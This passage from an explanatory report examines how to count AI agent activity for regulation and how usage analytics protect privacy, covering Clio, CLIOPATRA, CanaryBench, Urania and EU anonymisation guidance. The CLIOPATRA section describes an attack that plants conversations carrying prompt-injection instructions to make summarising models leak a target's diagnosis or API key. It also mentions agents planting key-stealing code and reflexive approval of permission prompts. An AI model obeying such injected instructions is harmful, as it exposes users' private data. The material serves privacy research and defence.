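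Another option is to measure total running time, which adds up the time that all of a person's agents are active each day. Work split across parallel agents therefore still counts in full. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, did this for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which was possible because they ran several agents at once. Outside the company, running time at the 99th percentile rose by about 25% for organisational accounts and 50% for personal ones during the study. The measure includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses, so an agent that waits longer for slow software appears to do more work.

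The researchers also counted how many agents each person ran at the same time. This matters for oversight because one person can't closely follow five agents. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point. Two agents count as simultaneous if their turns overlap for more than 30 seconds, so a quick question in a second window can count as a second agent.

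Counting actions avoids most of the problems with elapsed time, since a faster model would not change the count. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and more than 500 in one session in 2,300. More skilled users had higher counts. Prompts in typical novice sessions led to about five actions, compared with 12 in expert sessions, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. A rule that treated more actions per prompt as more dangerous would therefore respond most strongly to the people who best understood the task.

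All three studies of running agents leave out some of the least supervised ones. The Claude Code findings cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. The June study excluded sessions that run from a single command with no further conversation, as well as agents that developers build with Anthropic's software kit. Anthropic acknowledges that such non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity and plans to develop a way to measure it. OpenAI's running times exclude batch scripts. None of these figures would include a script that starts an agent every night to clear the shop's refund backlog, although a rule about unattended agents should count it.

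### Whether a person is watching

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic sees this as evidence that trust grows gradually. However, the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had run about five a day. Such heavy users may have approved actions automatically from the start, so part of the increase may come from lighter users not reaching the higher session counts.

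A trigger based on automatic approval would depend on how experienced the provider's customers were. The share of sessions using automatic approval could rise because accounts got older on average, and fall when a popular launch brought in beginners. The trigger would also depend on the provider's settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user does not have to approve every step. In October, Anthropic announced that the same default would extend to most Claude apps on those plans. A count of sessions without manual approval would have jumped in August even if users had changed nothing. Anthropic says its tests show that the automated check catches more dangerous commands than people do. If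 so, the count would have risen while risk fell. A rule would have to specify whether an automated check counts as approval.

The same announcement gives reasons to doubt that manual approval shows real oversight. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. Most requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic thinks many people click through reflexively. Users are more critical of larger decisions and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic published these figures to justify its new default, so it had an interest in making manual review look weak. Still, the refund rule could have a similar problem, because a shop employee who approves 200 refunds in an afternoon without reading them would meet the requirement as fully as one who checks each complaint.

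Interruptions seem to be a better sign of attention, and they also become more common with experience. New Claude Code users interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. But among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, as Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions can increase because users are paying closer attention or because the agent is performing worse, and decrease for the opposite reasons, so it would be hard to set a threshold in either direction without knowing the cause.

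In the API study, Claude inferred human involvement from the text of each call. In manual validation, it was nearly always correct when it concluded that no person was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. One reason is that a transcript can contain writing from a person who isn't supervising the agent. In the kettle example, a classifier might mistake the complaint from Daniel Holt, the customer, for supervision. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper bound on the share of calls with human involvement, which leaves at least 27%, or about 270,000 calls in the sample, with no apparent human involvement. Anthropic can't see whether a person reviewed the work later, so 27% is a minimum only for what Claude could judge from the text.

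The 80% figure covers agents that appear to have any safeguard, including restricted permissions. An agent that can refund at most £50 would count even if nobody reviews its decisions. The figure would be useful for a rule about whether businesses limit their agents, but it does not measure the human approval that the refund rule requires.

People also appeared to be less involved in harder tasks. They appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The overall figure can therefore fall because people attempt harder tasks. If 70% of calls were simple and 30% complex, the total would be 81%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 73%, even though supervision of each kind of task had not changed. The drop might still reflect more risk, because complex tasks are harder to supervise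 step by step, but it would not show that people had become careless.

The June study looked instead at who makes decisions in Claude Code. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The refund agent would probably show a similar division, because the shop's owner sets the £50 limit and the agent decides each case. A low human share of execution decisions is therefore normal for agents and can't by itself distinguish a careful shop from a careless one.

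### How much harm an action could do

A regulator would ideally count harmful actions directly, and the closest measure in the February study is the risk score. Anthropic let Claude score actions using its general judgement instead of rigid criteria, so that it could take unexpected considerations into account. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as a way to compare actions. The cluster of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit had an average risk score of 2.2, while the cluster that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. A financial regulator might well reverse that order, and a new version of Claude might too. A rule that required action at a score of 5 would therefore depend on which model did the scoring.

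Averages can also hide dangerous actions. If 90 calls in a cluster score 1 and the other ten score 9, the average is 1.8. The number of calls above a given score would be more useful for a trigger than the cluster average, although it would still depend on the model's judgement.

In the riskiest cluster among the study's examples, agents planted hidden code to steal access keys and disguised it as ordinary software development. The cluster averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These may have been security tests, in which testers deliberately ask an agent to misbehave. A company that tested its agents every week would push the indicator up. A rule could exempt tests that companies declare in advance, but criminals could then try to pass off their attacks as tests.

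Irreversibility is easier to define than risk. Claude judged only 0.8% of calls irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an emailed apology would count the same as a transfer of someone's savings. The number of irreversible actions can also grow rapidly while their share stays small. If the total number of calls increased tenfold while the irreversible share halved to 0.4%, there would be five times as many irreversible actions. This could easily happen as coding agents spread, because they make many small edits that a user can undo.

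The breakdown by industry has a similar weakness. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of tool calls, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Because the sample gives extra weight to work with many small steps, the number of customer-service agents could grow while their share of calls fell. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields where mistakes matter more, such as finance. A count of calls in each field would show that spread more clearly than the shares do.

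Changes in the type of work can also matter within one product. In the June study, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October and April, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software includes deploying and configuring it, which can affect live systems, and monitoring it, which may only involve reading data. Anthropic checked some of its classifier's labels against telemetry, which is recorded automatically. In more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the telemetry showed that code had changed. This kind of check helps establish whether labels are accurate without anyone reading the transcripts.

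The refund rule could rely mainly on such recorded facts. Each tool call contains the tool's name and the details of the request, such as a refund of £40. A simple program could count the refund calls and add up their values without having a model judge how risky they were. New users, faster models and security tests would have less effect on these figures, particularly if the rule counted only requests above a certain amount. The main difficulty is that customers name their own tools. One shop might call its tool "issue refund" and another "adjust balance", so the provider would still need a classifier to decide which tools move money. But the classifier would only have to classify each tool once, and staff could check the most used tools by hand.

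### How much work people give to agents

Some measures track overall growth in agent use, regardless of the task. Codex's weekly active users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Some of this growth probably came from easier access, because OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts during the study period. Fewer than 1% of people who had recently used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal plan had used Codex, compared with 17.3% on organisational plans. However, Codex produced 16.5% of output tokens from personal accounts and 63.3% from organisational ones. A rule based on Codex's share of users would therefore give a much lower estimate of agent activity than one based on its share of output.

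It is also unclear which of these users are using agents. OpenAI's researchers treat Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot, but in one week of June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. Counting by product therefore leaves out the ChatGPT turns that used tools and includes the Codex turns that only exchanged text. Counting by tool use treats a quick web search as agent activity, which is why Johnston and colleagues regard tool use as an imperfect measure of agency.

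Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete each requested task without AI. The proportion of users who made at least one request that would take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. They conclude that tasks have become more complex, but the rise could also come from people sending more requests. If 1% of all requests were that large, someone who sends ten a month would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and someone who sends 30 would have about a 26% chance. Measuring the proportion of requests that are large, rather than the proportion of users who make one, would separate the two explanations.

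Like METR's measure, this one expresses the difficulty of a task in human working time, but it counts the tasks people request, whether or not the agent completes them. It also covers only a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data, so it excludes business accounts, where a refund agent would be more likely to appear.

OpenAI has also begun to study those customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to workers' roles and the tasks in their messages. One of its samples contained more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organisations. The paper found growing use across many kinds of job and task, including writing, technical work and communication. It shows that a provider can produce aggregate figures about business customers, which the earlier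 studies of Claude and ChatGPT conversations left out. But because it classifies messages, it can show that a customer-service team uses ChatGPT but not how many actions an agent took for that team.

### Counts from other positions

Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an agent that works inside its web browser, Comet, which launched in July 2025. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied how people used Comet, drawing on what Euronews (2025) describes as hundreds of millions of queries. They sorted queries into 90 tasks, and the ten most common made up 55% of queries. Overall, 55% of queries were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Shopping made up about 10%, according to EMARKETER, a market research company.

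Shopping queries can rise sharply without any increase in purchases, because a person can ask an agent to compare kettles without buying one. The early users were mostly highly educated people in rich countries, so the mix of queries could also change as other people start using the product. Perplexity's researchers reported which websites the agent visited most, but this doesn't show what it was allowed to do there. The number of purchases the agent completed would be a better indicator of spending.

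Perplexity employees helped write the study of their own product, and OpenAI and Anthropic employees helped write the research on Codex and Claude Code. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* makes this point about a later Comet study, three of whose four authors worked for Perplexity. The same reservation applies to any trigger that relies on a provider's own figures.

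Researchers outside these companies have to look for evidence of agents in public places such as GitHub, a site where developers share code. The June study of Claude Code cites research that detected signs of coding agents in an estimated 16% to 23% of 128,000 public projects at the end of October 2025. The rate was more than twice as high among projects created afterwards. The method relies on configuration files and credits that agents leave behind, so it misses people who remove them.

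Another approach is to count the tools that developers make for agents. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford examined 177,436 tools from 19,388 public Model Context Protocol servers, which are programs that make tools available to agents. He found the servers on GitHub and a public registry. He used a model to sort the tools into those that only read data, those that help with reasoning, and those that act on something outside the agent, for example by editing files or sending money. Human experts agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

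Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, which suggests that developers increasingly want agents to do things as well as look things up. But downloads only record installations, so Stein could not observe whether an agent ever called a tool. He assumed that each installation represented one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a server with ten tools and an agent uses one of them a thousand times, the method counts ten uses.

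The payment figures show how such a count can mislead. The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over the same period, the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to about 177,000. Counts of servers and tools are not strictly comparable, but payment tools seem to have grown at about the same rate as public tools overall. Servers have also become easier to create. The share of new ones with signs of AI assistance in their code rose from 6% to 62%. A rule based on the number of payment tools could therefore trigger a response just because software had become easier to write.

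Stein also put figures from several sources into the same occupational categories. The table shows the share of activity associated with computer and mathematical jobs.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Queries | 30% |
| Anthropic's API | API usage | 52% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58% |
| Public agent tools | Tools published | 66% |
| Public agent tools | Downloads | 92% |

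The sources cover different products and periods, so the unit of measurement explains only part of the difference between their figures. The download figure is probably too high because the people who install tools from these sites are mostly developers. A business that adds a ready-made connector to its chatbot does not appear in the downloads. If a regulator used only one of these sources to decide whether agents had spread beyond software, the answer would depend heavily on which source it chose.

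The location of users is just as uncertain, which matters for a national regulator. Stein estimated users' locations from the internet addresses that downloaded 528 of the servers. According to most of the paper's figures, about half of these downloads came from the United States, but its conclusion gives 57%. The sample also comes from a Western-focused site, so it probably underrepresents countries where developers use other sources.

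Counting public tools still has advantages over using providers' records, because it requires no access to private conversations and can give early warning. An unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude.ai four months later, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT eight months later. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England to monitor agents that make payments in this way.

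The method may become less useful as agents rely more on general-purpose tools such as web browsers. The share of downloads going to such tools rose from 41% to 50% during the study, and download records do not show whether an agent used a browser to read the news or issue refunds. Agents may also start writing their own tools without publishing them. Stein recommends public tool data mainly for early, exploratory questions, followed by interviews and usage records. If refund tools began to spread quickly, for example, a regulator could ask providers how many refunds their models were requesting before deciding whether to impose a new duty.

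## Protecting users when counts are released

A provider that tells a regulator how many refunds its models request has to process conversations that contain names, complaints and business secrets. The regulator receives totals, and perhaps short descriptions of what people were doing. How much these reveal about any one person depends on what the provider removed and what the reader already knows. Anthropic has documented its protections in unusual detail, which has also made its tool the easiest for outside researchers to copy and attack.

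### Clio's four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small number of people or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 or a business of 15. In the kettle conversation, Daniel Holt's name and the shop's name would both count. Clio has four layers of protection against releasing such details.

| Layer | Effect on the kettle conversation | How it can fail |
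|---|---|---|
| Conversation summary | Claude summarises the request under an instruction to omit private details, so "Daniel Holt of Leeds" should become "a customer" | The model may keep a detail that it does not recognise as identifying |
| Aggregation minimum | Clio discards the cluster unless it contains enough different accounts and enough conversations | The minimum counts accounts, even if one person controls many of them |
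| Cluster summary | Claude describes the whole cluster under the same instruction | The model may repeat a detail that survived in the summaries |
| Audit | A model reads every description and removes clusters that contain private information | The auditor may have the same blind spots as the models that wrote the text |

Anthropic tested the layers by having the auditing model score text at three stages of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. The scale runs from 1, for text that could single out an individual, to 5, for text with no identifying details. A request to improve a named person's CV scores 1, and a request for a jingle for a named start-up scores 2 because it identifies an organisation. Anthropic treats text that scores 1 or 2 as private and accepts text that scores 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

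About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the conversation summaries. That left roughly 75 summaries with private information for the later layers to filter. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The result depends on the auditor, which is a model with a prompt. Anthropic tested it on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained private information, and it classified 98% correctly. But staff and models had made the private examples by inserting fictional details into clean descriptions, so the test shows mainly that the auditor detects the kinds of details they thought to insert. The result also probably rests on a small sample. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, the analysis produced only about 50 descriptions, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true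 rate as high as 6%.

Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee because Clio publishes free text. Formal methods, such as k-anonymity, work most easily on tables. K-anonymity requires each person's record to match those of at least *k* − 1 other people. This is easy to check if the records contain only an age band and a region, but a written description has no fixed set of columns to compare. Anthropic relies on several imperfect layers of protection and measures how much private information gets through.

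Layers of privacy protection help most if they fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss one leak in ten would together miss one in a thousand, but if all three miss the same leaks, they would still miss one in ten. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated across stages, which seems likely when Claude models write the summaries, describe the clusters and audit the result.

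The full protections also apply only to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops both the audit and the aggregation minimum so that authorised staff can trace a cluster to accounts. A company that responded to a rising refund count by looking for the fraudsters would therefore move from a protected analysis to an unprotected one. A trigger rule should specify who may start such an investigation and who may see its results. The 2024 version of Clio also excluded analysis by geography to limit misuse, so a national regulator could not have used it to count refunds in its own country.

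### Summaries that quote their users

Privacy can fail without an attacker if a published description repeats what someone wrote. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. About 60% contained a "canary", an invented email address, phone number, postal address or phrase that could be recognised in the output. A program grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting representative examples.

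Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 exposed at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked, so the risk to each user was still low. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted text that matched the patterns of common identifiers, and no canaries leaked. But the deletion rules included patterns for the canaries themselves, so this result is weak evidence that the defences would catch identifying details in ordinary prose, such as "the Leeds customer with the cracked kettle". Mehta acknowledges that pattern matching misses such descriptions. The experiment also did not test the two defences separately.

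These rates do not apply to Clio, which instructs a model to summarise conversations without quoting private details. The data lost to the defence matters more for a trigger. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but the missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, and probably a similar share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove many unusual activities while barely changing the total. A count of all refund requests would still be released, but a new and still rare kind of refund fraud might not be.

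### CLIOPATRA and the planted crowd

An aggregation minimum hides each person in a crowd, which protects them only if the rest of the crowd is real users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker supplies the rest of the crowd.

Suppose an attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis they discussed with a chatbot. The attacker submits many conversations that resemble the one the target probably had. The tool groups conversations by similarity, so it may put the target's in the same cluster. The planted conversations bring the cluster up to the minimum size, although only the target's conversation contains anything new to the attacker. They also include instructions to the summarising models to keep the medical detail, a technique known as prompt injection. If every stage works, the published description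 reveals the diagnosis.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, built from the published method, rather than the live system. They added synthetic medical chats, one at a time, to 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. They repeated this for 100 target chats with four families of models. In the most successful setting, which used Qwen models, the attack extracted the diagnosis from 65% of the chats, and 98% of its answers were correct.

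With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the prompts, the attack gave an answer for only 17% of the chats, but every answer was correct. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone would have been right about 24% of the time on those same chats. The attack is more dangerous than its 17% success rate suggests, because its answers were reliable, while a guesser doesn't know which guesses are right.

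The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of chats in a dataset of 1,000, 8% in one of 10,000, and 2% (two chats out of 100) in one of 100,000. Anthropic's 2026 research runs drew about 250,000 conversations each. Nobody has tested the attack at that size, but the trend suggests an even lower success rate. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a serious privacy failure for a few people is still a failure, because protection has to cover unusual users as well as average ones.

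Across the four model families, the attack exposed the diagnosis in 163 cluster descriptions, and Clio's auditing model flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible score. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information. This reasoning holds for a reader who knows nothing else, but the attacker already knows whose conversation it is.

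The disagreement is partly about what counts as private. Clio's instructions mention names, places, contact details and proper nouns, while Annamalai and colleagues also count ages and illnesses. In their tests, even without an attack, the Claude model that summarised conversations kept the disease in 49 of 100 cases. Tamkin and colleagues found private information in 1.5% of summaries, but they used a scale on which mentioning an illness is acceptable if the patient can't be identified.

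The researchers also tested the attack on clearly private information. They wrote 100 requests to build an app for a named company, each including an API key, a password that software uses to access a service. An attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered the key in 56% of cases. The requests asked the model to reproduce the name and key exactly, which probably made the keys easier to recover than they would be in practice. Still, agent sessions can contain passwords, customer records and internal file names, so publishing descriptions of them puts more private information at risk than publishing descriptions of ordinary chats.

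### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial audit

In August 2026, when it released results to outside researchers, Anthropic published a privacy threat model, a statement of the harms its releases should prevent and the attackers they should withstand. It lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- attributing a sensitive fact to members of a small group, such as one religious congregation
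- linking a recognisable organisation to a private activity, such as an unannounced product

Anthropic bases its imagined attacker on the "motivated intruder" in guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, who is competent and uses any publicly available resource. It assumes the attacker also has access to the most capable AI models. An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Narrowing it to twenty people might do little harm if they like swimming, but is far more serious if they want advice on ending a relationship.

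Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number by subtraction. If a cluster of 100 conversations has 70% rated as low frustration and 29% as medium, the remaining conversation must have been rated high. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm in itself, but anyone who publishes counts in fixed categories, the approach best suited to a trigger, has to watch for it. If a monthly table gave the total number of refund requests and the figures for every industry except a small one, a reader could work out the missing figure. The provider could prevent this by merging the small industry with a larger one or withholding the total.

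Anthropic gave the threat model and the finished clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to break the protections. The team could not re-identify anyone or find a violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because many of the project's users had included distinctive phrases in their conversations that remained in the cluster's description.

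Anthropic does not regard this as a privacy violation, since the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. It considers the exposure of a private tool very unlikely, because many unrelated users would have to be using it and the studies excluded business customers. But a count of agents would need to include business customers, and such a link could reveal more about them. If a software company sold its refund agent to hundreds of shops, a distinctive phrase in a description could identify the product and expose a fault in it. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and run the Imperial team's linking method itself before future releases.

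### Whether planting conversations is practical

The audit and the CLIOPATRA experiments tested different attackers. The Imperial team received clusters that Anthropic had already produced, so it could not influence them. Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and did not find them a serious risk. It thinks the attack is possible but would take effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would then have to survive random sampling, group tightly together, and get past both the automated audit and staff who read every cluster.

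Annamalai and colleagues disagree with this assessment. They argue that wider access gives outside researchers, or people who know them, both a motive and the details needed to aim an attack. They cite an Anthropic report from September 2026 as evidence that malicious actors can submit conversations on a huge scale. More generally, they think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most obviously practical one. Anthropic does consider dishonest researchers, and it reviews study designs and tries them on public data first. Neither step would stop a researcher with an innocent design from telling a friend about it, though the friend would still need to know the sampling dates.

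Random sampling is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour. If a study samples one conversation in a hundred, an attacker could plant a hundred times as many to compensate, but the target's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of selection. The CLIOPATRA experiments always included the target in the dataset. With 1% sampling, an attack that worked on 2% of targets in a large sample would have an overall chance of success of about one in 5,000. Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable for an occasional research study.

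A trigger would remove some of these obstacles for an attacker. A fair rule would state its question, categories and schedule in advance, so that companies knew what could set it off. A rule about rare and severe events would also have to cover all traffic, so users would lose the protection that sampling provides. An attacker would then know when to plant conversations and could be sure that the target's conversation was included.

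A trigger does not need the published descriptions that leaked in these experiments. If the provider releases only totals for a fixed list of categories, there is no published text in which planted instructions could make a diagnosis appear. Annamalai and colleagues accept that such extraction would be unlikely against OpenAI's system, which uses fixed labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They warn, though they did not test this, that an attacker could still use planted accounts to help a small group reach 100, then subtract the known accounts to learn the target's category. This possibility makes a minimum number of accounts weak protection when accounts are free and easy to create.

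### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a protection that does not depend on who else is in the data. It limits how much any one record can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, state the standard definition, which a release must satisfy for every possible pair of datasets that differ by one record:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the procedure that produces the release, x and x′ are the two datasets, and E is any set of possible results, such as "the published count is above 1,200". Under this formula, adding or removing one conversation can raise the probability of E to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ, which might be one in 100,000.

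Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which limits an attacker very little in the worst case. These are upper limits, so a real attacker may learn much less.

To meet the definition, a provider adds random noise to the count. Suppose 1,204 conversations in a month asked for an automatic refund script. The provider could add a random whole number, usually close to zero, drawn from a distribution like a bell curve but with a sharper peak. At ε = 1, the published count would be exactly 1,204 about 46% of the time and within three of it about 97% of the time. A reader who saw 1,205 could not tell whether the shop owner's conversation was included, even if the reader had written all the others,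 so planting fake conversations would not help an attacker.

The guarantee weakens as the provider publishes more about the same records, because the epsilons add up. Two releases from the same conversations, each at ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2. If each monthly count covers only that month's conversations, the protection for any single conversation stays at ε = 1. But a person who uses the service every month appears in all twelve counts, so the protection for that person's whole year weakens to ε = 12.

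The definition also does not specify what counts as a record. If each refund request is a record, a shop that made 1,000 requests gets little protection, because removing the shop would change the count by far more than the noise could hide. To protect the whole shop, a provider must limit how many requests each shop can add to the count and scale the noise to that limit. With a limit of 1,000 and ε = 1, the typical error is about 1,000. This may be acceptable in a national total but would overwhelm the count for a small industry. How much error is acceptable for a trigger depends on how its threshold is set.

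### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, built Urania to show that a tool like Clio could offer such a guarantee for descriptions as well as counts. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A clustering algorithm with added noise chooses the centres of the clusters. The program then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but does not publish the assignments.
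3. The program adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a list of about 200 prepared in advance. The program counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise, and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes a description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation or summary.

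The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords, plus any used to prepare the list. The protection holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions. If planted text tricked the model in step 4, it would affect only that conversation's keywords, and the noise already accounts for five keywords per conversation. Liu and colleagues point out that Clio's protection depends on how its models behave, which may change with a new version.

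The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also ran a simplified copy of Clio without formal privacy and measured how many of the copy's topics appeared in Urania's descriptions. The table shows the results. The total ε includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Researchers' label | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics recovered |
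|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the strongest privacy setting allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 150, and it recovers only 8% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the clustering, because noise moves the centres away from real conversations and leaves some centres with none. They suspect that certain kinds of conversation disappear systematically but could not determine which, and someone looking for a new and unusual use of agents would need to know that.

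Urania looks better on other measures. When a model compared pairs of descriptions, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model scored the descriptions separately, both versions averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so even the chosen descriptions were generally poor. The average similarity in meaning stayed about the same at every setting, including the one without privacy, which suggests that this measure is too crude to detect the missing topics.

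Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack against Urania. They used ε = 25 for a rough comparison with Clio's audit, though they consider it too weak for real use. The proportion of correct answers fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model, because noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At ε = 50, it returned to 100% for one family of models. Their results support differential privacy over automated audits, but only at settings where much of the useful detail may be lost.

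This trade-off is less severe for a trigger. Noise hides small topics but barely affects the count of a large, fixed category. A provider could publish noisy counts and keep the cluster descriptions for its own staff, who would use them to decide what to count next. The guarantee would cover only the published figures. Liu and colleagues note that it does not protect against the risks of collecting all the conversations in one place.

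### What European law treats as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). A provider and a regulator can therefore share a table of usage counts freely only if it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on what counts as anonymous in July 2026 and is accepting comments until 30 October.

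Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) splits this into two questions: whether the information relates to a person at all, and whether that person can be identified. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous. The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) warn that deleting names isn't enough, because combinations of details, links to other datasets, or inferences from aggregate figures can still reveal people.

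The answer also depends on who holds the data. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. Suppose a table shows one refund request for a cracked kettle in Leeds. A regulator with no other records may be unable to identify Mr Holt, but the payment company could match the row to its own transactions. A provider may therefore be able to give a regulator more detail in confidence than it could safely publish, provided the regulator cannot combine the figures with other records that identify people.

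Anthropic checks its releases against three criteria from the draft. No combination of details should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, and the data should not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The CLIOPATRA experiments suggest why all three are necessary. The leaked descriptions contained no names, but an attacker could use them to draw a specific conclusion about someone the attacker already had in mind.

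Even when the released counts are anonymous, the GDPR governs how they are produced, because the conversations remain personal data while the provider's models read, summarise and count them. The GDPR protects people but not companies, so a retailer's refund figures could be fully exposed without breaching it, although they might reveal personal data if the retailer were a sole trader.

### Harms that remain after aggregation

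Tamkin and colleagues warn that aggregate figures may reveal sensitive information about a community without revealing anything about any one person. For example, if a provider reported that attempts to obtain false refunds were most common among speakers of a particular language, honest customers who spoke it might face extra checks. A higher aggregation minimum would not reduce this harm, and it would make the claim look more reliable. Differential privacy doesn't prevent the harm either, because it hides each person's contribution but preserves broad patterns. Anthropic's threat model covers small, identifiable groups and leaves wider concerns to the design and approval of each study. A regulator would have to consider those wider concerns when choosing which breakdowns to request.

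Published counts can also expose information about businesses. Suppose two retailers make nearly all the refund requests in one industry. Each could subtract its own figure from the published total to estimate how many refunds its rival had issued. An aggregation minimum would not prevent this if hundreds of small shops were also in the count. The total would need enough noise to hide a whole retailer's contribution, or the regulator would have to keep it confidential.

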